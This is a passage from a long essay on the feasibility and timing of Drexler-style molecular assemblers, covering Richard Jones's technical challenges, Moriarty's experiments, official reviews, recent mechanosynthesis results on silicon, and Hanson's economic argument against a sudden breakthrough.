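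Drexler protested that he was not responsible for the artist's picture of a submarine that the article mocked. Jones sympathised, but pointed out that the preface to Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes molecular manufacturing as the application of mechanical engineering to chemistry. The military argument depends more on a factory than on a submarine. A sealed, dry factory would have no fluid to drag on its parts or collide with them, but it would still have thermal motion and stickiness, because the atoms of any warm solid vibrate and surfaces attract each other more strongly in a vacuum.

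### Why a precise tip is not enough

The simplest case of thermal vibration is a part that behaves like a spring. If the spring has stiffness k_s, the average squared displacement is

x² = kT ÷ k_s.

At 300 kelvin, the thermal energy kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, which typically displaces a tool tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long. The tip would be more than half a bond length out of place along a given axis only about one time in 7,000. Doubling the stiffness would reduce this to about one in ten million, so a somewhat stiffer arm would make such errors very rare.

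Jones did not dispute this. In an exchange on Soft Machines, he called the relevant chapter of *Nanosystems* a sound basis for such calculations and accepted Drexler's analysis of a robot arm as far as it went. He thought a precise tip was necessary but not obviously sufficient, because the arm is "absurdly simple" and has no interlocking parts. In a gearbox, the wheels all vibrate, as do the axles and mountings that hold them. Many simulations had left this out by fixing some atoms in space.

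For comparison, Jones cited his department's workshop, which could easily cut a one-inch part to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The same relative precision for a part ten nanometres long is 0.001 nanometres. By the spring formula, this requires a stiffness of about 4,000 newtons per metre, 400 times that of the tip above. A solid cube of diamond ten nanometres wide would keep its length to within 0.001 nanometres. But a diamond rod of the same length, one nanometre thick and fixed at one end, would sway from side to side by about 0.13 nanometres, nearly the length of a bond. Doubling its thickness would cut the movement to a quarter. Jones's worry is therefore much more serious for slender parts than for thick ones, and a designer can make parts steadier by making them bulkier.

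Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group that expected assemblers soon, called the workshop standard a red herring. He argued that molecular parts can flex without wearing out, so a bearing's inner ring could be slightly too large and stretch the outer one. When Jones asked him to calculate the stress, Phoenix replied, citing graphs in *Nanosystems*, that the gap could vary by 0.06 nanometres without much changing the resistance to rotation. Jones answered that a tight fit would press on each atom with a force of tenths of a nanonewton, and that simulations of diamond surfaces at such loads show substantial friction. He also thought the strain energy would be an uncomfortable share of the energy needed to rearrange bonds. Phoenix said the designer could loosen the fit instead, and that a factory would need only a few kinds of bearing.

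Phoenix was right that a machine does not have to meet a machinist's standard if its parts tolerate squeezing, but he was describing only a bearing. Jones wanted a simulation, at realistic temperatures, of a moderately complex machine whose supports also vibrate. When a commenter suggested a gearbox that fits in a cube 100 nanometres wide, Jones agreed that this was the sort of thing he had in mind and proposed a watch escapement as another example.

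The closest thing to such a test was a Caltech group's simulation of a planetary gear, and supporters of assemblers disagreed about how it had gone. Freitas and Merkle cited the group's work as evidence that molecular gears work well even above their design speed. But Jones quoted to Phoenix a statement on the Foresight Institute's website that the group had run the gear about a thousand times too fast, "with predictable results".

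### The other five challenges

Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005) lists thermal noise as one of six problems and describes the research needed on each. He wrote the list as if he were refereeing a request for $50 million. He told a commenter that he would reject the request but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to return in two years.

Jones first questioned whether the parts would keep their shape. Software for drawing molecules generally treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly strained. But atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than atoms inside a solid, and they often shift into a new pattern, which physicists call surface reconstruction. A gear a few nanometres wide is largely surface. Some small diamond clusters are most stable with a graphite-like coating, and a gear that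 grew such a coating would no longer mesh. Jones asked for quantum-chemical calculations to check whether particular parts are stable, followed by simulations in which bonds can break and form.

Freitas and Merkle replied to Jones's IEEE Spectrum article, *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture*, in a 2008 letter, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They wrote that most tiny diamond crystals do not turn to graphite if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface. In *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, Jones cited calculations by Jean-Yves Raty and colleagues in which diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged even with ideal caps. Both statements can be true because the outcome depends on size and shape, so each part needs its own calculation.

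By then Freitas, Merkle and others had simulated a tool placing pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface at room temperature. Brian Wang, a supporter who often commented on the blog, said the work had taken more than 10,000 hours of computing and accused Jones of moving the goalposts. Jones welcomed the work but said it addressed whether a tool could add atoms to a flat surface. He had asked whether the finished and half-built gears would hold their shape, as the original wording of the challenge confirms.

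The next problem was friction, since small machines have a lot of surface for their volume and micrometre-scale devices often fail because their parts stick. Supporters expected molecular machines to avoid this because their surfaces would be perfectly smooth and clean. There is good evidence that some surfaces slide easily. Freitas and Merkle pointed to superlubricity, in which friction almost vanishes between rigid surfaces whose atoms do not line up, and to an experiment by John Cumings and Alex Zettl in which one carbon nanotube slid inside another with hardly any resistance.

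Jones doubted that small diamond parts would be rigid enough to behave this way. He preferred to think of friction at this scale as energy leaking from the machine's motion into other vibrations. There would be no leak if the force on a bond were exactly proportional to its stretch, as in an ideal spring. Real bonds depart from this rule when they stretch far enough, and some of the energy that should turn the wheel becomes heat. Where he could compare *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, Drexler's estimates of friction were much too low. Jones asked researchers to apply a decade of new work on nanoscale friction to these machines, and to simulate simple ones being driven. Heat also matters to the earlier challenge, because a hot gear is more likely to rearrange its surface.

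Supporters often claimed enormous power for rigid nanomachines, based on an electrostatic motor that Drexler outlined in *Nanosystems*. The motor resembles a Van de Graaff generator running backwards. Charge passes between different materials by tunnelling, in which electrons cross a narrow gap without the two sides touching. The current typically falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of gap, so the motor needs very exact spacing. The metals it may require also tend to have unstable surfaces. Jones wanted somebody to specify every atom of the motor and test the design.

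This is probably the weakest of his six challenges, because an assembler needs some source of motion but not this particular motor. In comments that another reader posted on the blog, Michael Vassar replied that a different motor might work, and that diamond or nanotube pistons could carry power in from larger machinery.

The need for a sealed environment is harder to avoid. Stray molecules of water or oxygen would react with the exposed surfaces, so the machinery must run in an extreme vacuum, yet raw materials have to get in and products out. Jones called this the feed-through problem. He knew from laboratory experience that vacuum systems fail where something passes through the wall. Drexler had sketched a "molecular mill" that would admit only chosen molecules, and supporters cited the pumps in cell membranes as proof that such a device can exist. Jones answered that those pumps work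 because they are flexible, and that they let some wrong molecules through. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle argued that manufacturers often make products in cleaner conditions than the products are used in. Jones agreed, but noted that a computer chip can stay sealed because only electrical signals cross its casing.

As a test, Jones asked for the design of a valve made of rigid materials that would exclude water and oxygen "with 100% efficiency". This was too strict, and Jones told a commenter that he thought the laws of thermodynamics forbid perfect separation by osmosis. But keeping a contaminant a million billion times rarer inside than outside takes at least 0.9 electronvolts per molecule expelled, which is a modest amount of chemical energy. If each filter passes one wrong molecule in a thousand, three in series might pass one in a billion. Drexler's billion-atom replicator could survive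 roughly that rate even if a single intruder ruined a copy. Physics therefore allows an adequate filter, but Jones's complaint was that nobody had designed one.

A factory with purified feedstock would have a much easier task than a medical robot, which would have to find a few useful molecules among the proteins in blood and keep its valves clear of the rest. A military replicator that fed on seawater or soil would face a problem at least as bad. A commenter suggested putting the medical robot's hard machinery inside a soft coating.

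### From soft to hard

The last challenge was to explain how engineers would get to such machines from present technology. Supporters disagreed about the route. Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with diamond directly, using the fine-tipped microscopes that can already move single atoms, a plan that Moriarty had criticised in detail. Jones asked them to work with people who use these microscopes. Drexler still preferred to start with soft, cell-like machines. Jones liked this starting point but could not see how it would lead to hard machines, because the soft machines need water and the hard ones must exclude it. He asked for a concrete proposal.

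Drexler later denied that there was any gap. He wrote on his blog that soft and hard machines form a continuum, and that living things have joined soft molecules to hard minerals since a bacterium first attached itself to a grain of rock. Jones agreed that soft structures can direct the growth of hard ones, and named laboratories that were doing it, but he did not know of any organism that used a hard material as a moving part of a molecular machine. He was still skeptical in 2014. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he considered it completely unclear how anyone would make the transition from soft to hard machines, but impossible to rule out on specific technical grounds.

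Jones's preferred route, soft machines, would also be a slow way to reach an assembler breakthrough. In 2009 he wrote that researchers had become good at making structures that assemble themselves but had only begun to imitate the way cells sense and process chemical signals. Self-replication, which the breakthrough would also require, seemed to him "quite out of reach" for any synthetic system.

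### Was the problem money?

Freitas and Merkle called most of these difficulties "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied that this was a matter of opinion until the show had started. In an earlier debate at Nottingham, the physicist Laurence Eaves had told supporters that he saw no "show-starters" either.

They differed more sharply over why so little had happened. Jones had referred to fifteen years of intense research, and Freitas and Merkle answered that diamondoid machinery had received none. They estimated in comments on his blog that their employer, the nanotechnology company Zyvex, had spent about $900,000 on the subject between 1999 and 2005, and that their institute had added no more than $100,000. The American government's nanotechnology programme was spending about a billion dollars a year on other things. Freitas and Merkle agreed with several of Jones's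 requests for calculations and asked him to suggest collaborators or sources of funding.

Jones pointed to DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers build shapes and simple machines from strands of DNA. The field had no national programme and no product close to market. Ned Seeman had kept it going almost alone for years, but by 2006 Jones found more than 500 papers citing one important paper from 1998. Scientists had judged the field promising from its early results and found money where they could. Jones thought diamondoid machinery had little funding because it had not persuaded scientists.

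The comparison is fair but not decisive. A chemist can start working in DNA nanotechnology with ordinary equipment and publish within a year or two, while work on a diamondoid gear may produce nothing publishable until several hard problems are solved. Scientists might reasonably avoid diamondoid work even if it would eventually succeed. The small budget shows that few people had tried, so the lack of progress is only modest evidence of impossibility.

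In a later interview, which the Foresight Institute reprinted in part, Jones said a new design program from the company Nanorex had led to some progress on stability, thermal noise and friction until about 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor or the feed-throughs. James Lewis, writing for the institute, conceded that the issues Jones had raised "remain largely unanswered".

### A long route

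The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had written that a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. Jones thought this highly implausible even if scientists already understood everything they needed and only the engineering remained. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008), he compared the gap between current research and swarms of intelligent nanobots to the gap between a horse and buggy and interplanetary travel. He did not expect current projects to produce the world that singularity believers foresaw, at least "not in the next century".

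If each component needs its own research programme, a state could not go quickly from a promising laboratory result to an arsenal. Running all the programmes at once would not easily shorten the work, because the problems affect one another. For example, a stiffer gear may be heavier and need a stronger motor, which produces heat that loosens the gear's surface. Design-ahead also works less well if nobody knows which gears would keep their shape. Jones called for much more design by computer, but he wanted it checked often against experiments, which take time.

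Jones's critique is a stronger argument against an early breakthrough than against a sudden one, because slow progress can still end in a sudden breakthrough. A factory with excellent gears and a leaking filter would soon contaminate itself, so solving the last problem might matter more than solving the other five. The critique would count against a sudden breakthrough if the parts were useful separately. Wang thought they would be, and described markets worth billions of dollars for precise filters and better molecular sensors.

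Unlike Jones, Vassar expected friction and thermal noise to make little difference to the pace of change. He thought they might force some redesign and slow the machines by a factor of two or three, which could spread "the first year of radical transformation" over two years. This estimate assumes a finished machine that runs less well than its designers hoped, so it does not address Jones's concern about how long it would take to build one.

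In the 2014 conversation, Jones also doubted that nanofactories, once they existed, could produce weapons quickly and cheaply. He said their products would have to repay the cost of development, as transistors do. This is a good account of what a company would charge, but it is less convincing for a government, which might pay for development once and then care only about the cost of each additional weapon.

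### Jones on AI

Jones has applied some of this reasoning to AI, mainly to what AI could do with matter. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, superhuman AI in 2029, and a singularity (a point beyond which change becomes too rapid to foresee) in 2045. Twenty years later, in *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones wrote that nobody could doubt the huge progress in AI, while Drexler's project was still largely unrealised. He left open whether current systems were on the way to superhuman ability. But Kurzweil's singularity also requires control over the physical world, and it depends on nanotechnology for that control.

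Jones wrote that enthusiasts in Silicon Valley expect advanced AI to supply the missing nanotechnology. He thought this might be plausible if politics had held the field back. He did not believe it had, since a young scientist can make a career by proving a Nobel laureate wrong, and disputes in the United States did not constrain researchers in China. If the problem came from drawing the wrong lessons from biology, he was not sure AI would help.

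Jones's e-book *Against Transhumanism*, compiled from his essays, covers nanotechnology, the origins of transhumanism and the idea of copying a human mind into a computer. His case against mind copying resembles his case against diamond gears. In a review of a Robin Hanson book, posted on his blog Soft Machines, Jones explained that engineers can simulate a computer chip without following its atoms because its designers kept the logic separate from the physics underneath. Nothing in evolution required the brain to have that separation, so a faithful copy might have to include the behaviour of individual molecules. This argument has little force against machine intelligence that learns from data instead of copying a brain.

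Jones's doubt about whether AI would help with nanotechnology seems too strong in one respect. Most of the research he asked for in 2005 was calculations, simulations and detailed designs, all of which capable AI could plausibly speed up. AI could also explore soft machines as readily as rigid ones, so a mistaken preference for rigid designs need not hold it back. It would speed up work with a microscope tip less, because each attempt takes time however quickly the next one is planned.

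## What experiments and official reviews have found

Most of the argument over assemblers up to 2004 concerned machines that nobody was close to building. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, examined a narrower proposal, Robert Freitas's method for making a first tool for building diamond. Moriarty works with scanning-probe microscopes, which bring a fine tip close enough to a surface to image single atoms and sometimes move them. In Freitas's method, small cage-shaped molecules, each holding a pair of carbon atoms, would attach to a surface with the carbon pair facing down. Carbon-bearing gas would then grow a diamond handle onto the back of each cage, and a microscope would pull the finished tool free.

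Freitas and Merkle's group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, later worked Moriarty's practical objections into a public list of unsolved problems, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. Researchers have to make a reactive tip, check its structure without ruining it, and return it to the same spot to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres. A slightly misaligned tip will form the wrong bond. In a good laboratory vacuum, the tip has roughly 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule lands on it and spoils it.

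In 1,000 seconds, a machine working at Drexler's rate of a million operations a second would complete a billion operations, while an experimenter who needs ten minutes for each would finish one. Contamination is therefore a much worse problem for the first experiments than for a finished machine, which could also work in a very small sealed space. The Nanofactory Collaboration points out that a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres at the same pressure would hold less than one stray molecule on average (about a third of one, by the gas law). But the Collaboration concedes that the walls, seals and tools inside the box also shed molecules.

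Moriarty argued these points in a long correspondence with Chris Phoenix in 2004 and 2005. Much of it concerned whether a method that worked on diamond would work on other materials. A suitable material needs strong bonds that point in fixed directions, few loose bonds at its surface, and atoms that stay where the tool puts them. Metals don't meet the last requirement because their atoms move around at room temperature. Moriarty concluded that many materials could be used in principle but very few in practice. This doesn't rule out a diamond machine, but it is a problem for an assembler that needs metal parts, which Drexler's electrostatic motor may require.

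### The Nottingham debate

On 26 August 2005 the University of Nottingham held a public debate on the subject, and Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) published the transcript in *Nanotechnology*. David Forrest, who spoke for the supporters, said that experiments had already proved positional assembly. He cited work from 1999 in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee picked up a carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface and bonded it to an iron atom, at 13 degrees above absolute zero. Moriarty answered from the floor that this reaction relied on an electric current through the tip. He said nobody had done any experiments in mechanosynthesis, which means making bonds by mechanical positioning. Even the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, had only been calculated. The calculations modelled a small cluster of atoms at the end of the tip and left out the tip that would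 hold it.

Moriarty's claim was a little too strong. He himself mentioned that a Japanese group had pulled single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface with a force microscope in 2003, and the group had done so without using a voltage. He wanted to see this done on hydrogen-covered silicon or diamond, because those surfaces keep their shape, while most bare ones rearrange.

Despite their slogans, the supporters conceded that both the laboratory work and the modelling fell short. Forrest agreed that the laboratory work "is not there yet". John Storrs Hall, who was developing simulation software at Nanorex, admitted that the existing formulas for the forces between atoms gave very poor results in many of the cases that interested him. Hall said there were no showstoppers, but he defined a showstopper as knowledge that something cannot be done, not a lack of proof that it can. His claim was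 true by that definition, but the same is true of many things that will never work. According to the transcript, it was Peter Feibelman, not Laurence Eaves, who replied that there were no "showstarters" either. Eaves asked what would turn the cogs and invited the panel to draw the circuit on the blackboard.

Moriarty thought *Nanosystems* had a really good idea at its core, chemistry done atom by atom, and that Freitas and Merkle had chosen their approach well. But he objected to the leap from there to self-replicating assemblers within ten years.

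### Two official reviews

In a 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said they had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that assemblers were possible, and no interest in developing them from mainstream science or industry. Their inquiry into the subject was slight. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that only two pages of the report dealt with assemblers. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides.

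At the request of Congress, the US National Research Council examined the question more closely, in four pages of its report *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it declined to rely on them. It found them hard to evaluate because they concern what future technology could do in principle, which is neither ordinary science nor ordinary engineering. It concluded that the range of reactions the systems Drexler described could eventually perform, and their error rates, speed and energy efficiency, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

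Those four unknowns are most of the chemistry on which the military argument depends. The range of reactions determines whether an assembler can make all its own parts, which was Smalley's question. Speed determines how long each copy takes in the replication calculation. The error rate, which might have to be as low as one in a billion, determines whether the population grows at all. Efficiency determines how much heat the owner must remove. The committee was in effect saying that nobody could yet do the replication calculation. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory and asked supporters to name a few basic steps worth trying.

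### Diamond, then silicon

Moriarty won funding to try some of those steps himself. IEEE Spectrum later reported that his work was going badly on diamond and somewhat better on silicon. His team gave up on diamond after about ten months. Almost no one had imaged the relevant diamond surface atom by atom, and without an image an experimenter cannot tell whether a reaction has happened. Years of calculations about diamond tools had not revealed this difficulty. On silicon, the team used a tip to push pairs of surface atoms back and forth between two positions, a purely mechanical switch.

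By then other laboratories had been moving atoms for two decades. In 1990 IBM researchers slid 35 xenon atoms across cold nickel to spell the company's initials, but xenon sticks only weakly to nickel, without forming bonds. Later groups used the microscope's current to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon, then let a gas supply phosphorus atoms to the bare spots. This method has produced single-atom transistors. The tip controls where the gas molecules can attach, but they arrive at random angles. The method has reached near-atomic precision with only a few elements.

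CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose staff includes Freitas and Merkle, produced the first clear results in mechanosynthesis with purpose-built tools. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company was operating as Nanofactory Corporation by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017.

The tip of an ordinary scanning tunneling microscope is a sharp piece of metal, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, replaced the tip with a flat silicon chip and stood tall, three-legged molecules on the surface below. Each molecule acts as both the tip that images the chip and the tool that reacts with it. Its structure is known because chemists synthesized it. At its top are two carbon atoms capped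 with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive end. The operator then sets the voltage to zero and lowers the chip onto the molecule in steps of 0.05 nanometres until something reacts.

The first target was the one Moriarty had asked for in 2005, hydrogen on hydrogen-covered silicon. Calculations by Barrera and colleagues show how much position matters. When the two sides are slightly apart, the hydrogen atom faces a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, which would hold it for months at room temperature. When the machine pushes them closer, the barrier disappears and the atom crosses even in extreme cold.

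In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the tool to leave its carbon pair on the chip. They placed nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X shape and lengthened some pairs into chains of four carbon atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon and also carved an L-shaped pit by removing about ten silicon atoms one at a time.

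| Operation | Surface and temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | Hydrogen-covered silicon, 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Same | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair to four carbons | Same | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
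| Lengthen the other | Same | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon, 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon, 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same | Bare silicon, 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

### How much the silicon results settle

Smalley had warned that a robot arm would usually produce the wrong reaction. He was nearly right about bare silicon, where the tool left its carbon pair behind only 54 percent of the time and often tore out a silicon atom instead. Cowie and colleagues raised the success rate to 93 percent by covering the silicon with hydrogen and opening just two reactive spots where they wanted the carbon to go. Blue and colleagues wanted to remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which held the pair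 more tightly. They also shortened the tool's legs, and the new tool removed silicon every time. Drexler had told Smalley that if some conditions gave the wrong product, one could choose others. That worked here, in a vacuum and without an enzyme.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* treats the papers as the start of an experimental answer to the old dispute over whether physics permits reliable mechanical control of reactions outside water. That seems fair, since they are strong evidence that some such control is possible. They do much less to answer Smalley's later and better claim that the list of workable reactions would be very short, because the list so far consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding carbon in pairs. All of these reactions were carried out on silicon, and none has yet been shown on diamond. Only the bond-forming step is purely mechanical, since a voltage uncaps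 the tool and can also open the reactive spots. Each tool molecule works only once, so the operator then moves to a fresh one.

Reliability is the larger gap. The full sequence of four carbon-placing steps, which builds two four-carbon chains side by side on hydrogen-covered silicon, succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If each step succeeded 93 percent of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps would come out perfect about once in a thousand attempts. Blue and colleagues corrected one kind of mistake by picking up a silicon atom that had landed in the wrong place, and a practical machine would need to make such corrections constantly. Even the perfect record of 163 silicon removals is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. Showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one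 trial a second.

The experiments have begun to measure two of the National Research Council's four unknowns, the range of reactions and the error rate, but have barely measured the other two, speed and efficiency. The results so far give no reason to think the error rate cannot fall.

### Proteins, DNA and AI

Progress has been much faster on Drexler's preferred route, which began with designed proteins. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at Caltech found a general way to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape, using short strands as staples. *Small Machines*, a survey from about 2012, describes a later DNA container that opens and releases its cargo when it meets certain molecules on a cell. The survey also describes machines etched like computer chips as "decades away at best" from remotely matching the capabilities of life.

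AI has since taken over much of the design work. The 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) counts AI-designed proteins and robot-run laboratories among the foundations now in place, but still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a microscope system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that uses AI to manipulate individual molecules.

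Engineers can now design proteins to order, which was the first stage of Drexler's path. They have not reached the next stage, a more general assembler built from harder materials, and no one has yet worked out an answer to Jones's question about how to get from soft machines to hard ones.

### The missed forecast

Commentators often attribute to Drexler a forecast that assemblers would arrive about thirty years after *Engines of Creation*, or around 2016. Freitas and Merkle's group hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a version able to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so that forecast has not strictly failed. The sceptics looked much further ahead. Moriarty hoped that by 2040 a computer might build nanostructures without a human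 operator, and Robin Hanson has guessed that full nanotechnology needs another one to three centuries.

Assemblers might not exist yet because they are impossible, because they are much harder to build than Drexler thought, or because hardly anyone funded the work. All three explanations predict that there would be no assembler by now, so the absence of one does little to distinguish them. For example, somebody in 1986 might have given equal odds to these three possibilities and a fourth, in which assemblers are within reach and properly funded. The chance of seeing no assembler by 2026 might be 100 percent if they are impossible, 95 percent if they are very hard or unfunded, and 10 percent in the fourth case. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what was observed, then rescales the results to add up to one. With these numbers, the fourth possibility falls from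 25 percent to about 3 percent, and the other three rise to roughly a third each.

The silicon experiments count against the broad claim that assemblers are impossible, though a complete self-copying machine might still be out of reach for some undiscovered reason. They also suggest that the work is hard, since Nanofactory Corporation was already operating in 2008 and the 60-author paper on removing single hydrogen atoms came out seventeen years later.

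The case that poor funding has held the field back is also strong. GiveWell found that the American government's nanotechnology budget for 2015 exceeded $1.5 billion but included no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to it, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013. Jones thought $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Investors will fund tiny machines when they can see a product. Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports that a company raised $250 million to build machines from computer code, though at the scale of micrometres rather than atoms. CBN's results also followed funding from a banknote printer and the Canadian government.

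Progress was probably slow both because the work was hard and because its difficulty deterred funders. If lack of money was a large part of the problem, Drexler misjudged governments as well as chemistry. His military argument assumed that states would see the advantage of assemblers and race to build them, but no state is known to have tried.

Assemblers could arrive late and still arrive suddenly. The people GiveWell interviewed thought a close observer of the field would be extremely unlikely to be surprised, unless there was a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. CBN's work is consistent with that so far, since the company has published its methods and filed patents. But an observer can see a technology coming for years and still be unable to match the first country that gets it working. Open Philanthropy, which published a later copy of the review, listed the time between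 the first signs of feasibility and actual use as an open question. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are arguably those first signs, but they don't show whether the last steps will be as slow as the early ones.

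## Would nanotechnology arrive suddenly? The economic case for gradual progress

Someone can accept everything Drexler wrote about gears, bearings and reaction rates and still doubt that assemblers would arrive suddenly, as the economist Robin Hanson does. He is not hostile to the technology. In *Down and Out in Nanoland*, Hanson (1990) assumed that assemblers would tremendously increase total wealth, but argued that most people might still live near the edge of poverty.

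The economic case for gradual progress is largely Hanson's work, because few other economists have written about the question. When a member of an internet mailing list complained in 1996 that economists could not see how nanotechnology would unravel existing institutions, Hanson answered, "You probably mean me." David Friedman, the other economist who has written about nanotechnology at any length, mostly discusses how markets would work once assemblers exist.

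### The destination and the pace

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a response to Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, Hanson accepts Drexler's claim that full nanotechnology would bring factories not much bigger than their products, much faster retooling, and marginal costs close to those of energy, cooling and raw materials. Drexler's method, which he calls exploratory engineering, is to work out what known physical law allows, whether or not anyone can yet build it. But a calculation of what a finished factory could do doesn't show when it will be built, because the result would be the same whether people built it in 2040 or in 2400.

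Many intermediate capabilities lie between present techniques and that factory, and Hanson compares them to a landscape that people are crossing on foot. A sudden arrival would be like a helicopter carrying them to a distant valley, and Hanson thought Drexler had not explained what would make such a jump possible. Drexler's engineering is consistent with technology growing at its current rate for a few more centuries until it reaches physical limits. Hanson argues that it is equally consistent with growth falling to a tenth of that rate and continuing for millennia, while income per person sinks to subsistence.

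Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole journey would take between

27 years ÷ 0.3 = 90 years and 27 years ÷ 0.1 = 270 years,

which leaves 63 to 243 years from 2013. Hanson rounded this up to one to three centuries and asked for more expert estimates.

The percentage depends heavily on how one measures the distance. By Drexler's account, the largest three-dimensional structures that chemists could build with atomic precision grew from hundreds of atoms in 1986 to many millions in 2013. A one-kilogram carbon product would contain about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If that is the goal, the field had covered almost none of the distance measured in atoms, but about 17 percent measured in factors of ten (four out of twenty-three). At the same rate, it would need roughly another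 130 years. That agrees well with Hanson, although size is only one measure of progress and leaves out speed, cost and choice of materials.

But steady progress on this scale means that the largest structure doubles in size every two years. It would grow from a thousandth of the target size to the full size in the last twenty years of a process lasting more than 150 years. Somebody who counted only finished goods might call that sudden, even though the rate of doubling never changed.

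The only argument for suddenness Hanson could find in *Radical Abundance* was that people with full nanotechnology could do many things quickly. Drexler had written of a change as profound as the Industrial Revolution but "unfolding at Internet speeds". Hanson replied that jets can circle the world fast, but this hardly meant that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. This is a good answer to anyone who infers how quickly a technology will arrive from how quickly it works once finished. But Drexler's factories, unlike jets, would build more of themselves. Hanson's critique leaves out this difference, though he had written about it ten years earlier.

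### Drexler's replies

Drexler replied that he had described a potential for rapid change and had not predicted it. He also thought Hanson had extrapolated the wrong trend, and compared Hanson's method to forecasting airliners from progress in catapults. He argued that "nanotechnology" had become a marketing label, which governments had mostly used to fund materials science. Open Philanthropy draws a similar distinction. The official American definition covers carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning microscopes, none of which allows programmable manufacturing of large objects.

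The reply weakens Hanson's evidence, because a field that hardly anyone is trying to advance will not accelerate. But people who understood the distinction had expected faster progress. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler told Congress that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* describes a later workshop whose participants had to assume that nanofactories would arrive by 2022. This was a premise for an exercise, not a forecast, but the organisers evidently thought it reasonable.

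Hanson accepted that Drexler had not insisted on an early date, but he rejected the defence about suddenness because Drexler's discussion of military imbalances and terrorism relied on a sudden arrival throughout.

Drexler argues that development would come in stages and that the last stages could go very quickly. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) divides the route into four levels of fabrication. Industry already uses the first level, which includes ordinary chemical synthesis. The second consists of newer methods, such as DNA self-assembly. At the third level, small molecular machines build other molecular structures under programmed control, and at the fourth, large arrays of such machines make products big enough to see. Each level supplies parts for the next, in a "ladder of incremental improvements".

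Drexler and Pamlin give two reasons why progress might speed up. Stiff, strongly bonded parts are easier to model than floppy proteins, so design would get easier as engineers advanced. Fabrication would also become much faster, so a finished design could become a testable product in minutes or hours instead of months or years. They admit that any projection of the pace is highly uncertain.

A staged route could still end abruptly. Suppose the first step takes ten years and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The total is less than 20 years, however many steps there are. The first four steps take 18.75 years, and all the rest together take at most fifteen months. If there were ten steps, a rival two years behind would still be on the fourth step when the leader finished. Drexler makes much the same point about rivals in a passage from *Radical Abundance* that Hanson quotes.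 He writes that competitors usually reach a technological threshold years apart, and that the difference with nanotechnology is "the potential speed of advanced-stage development and scale up".

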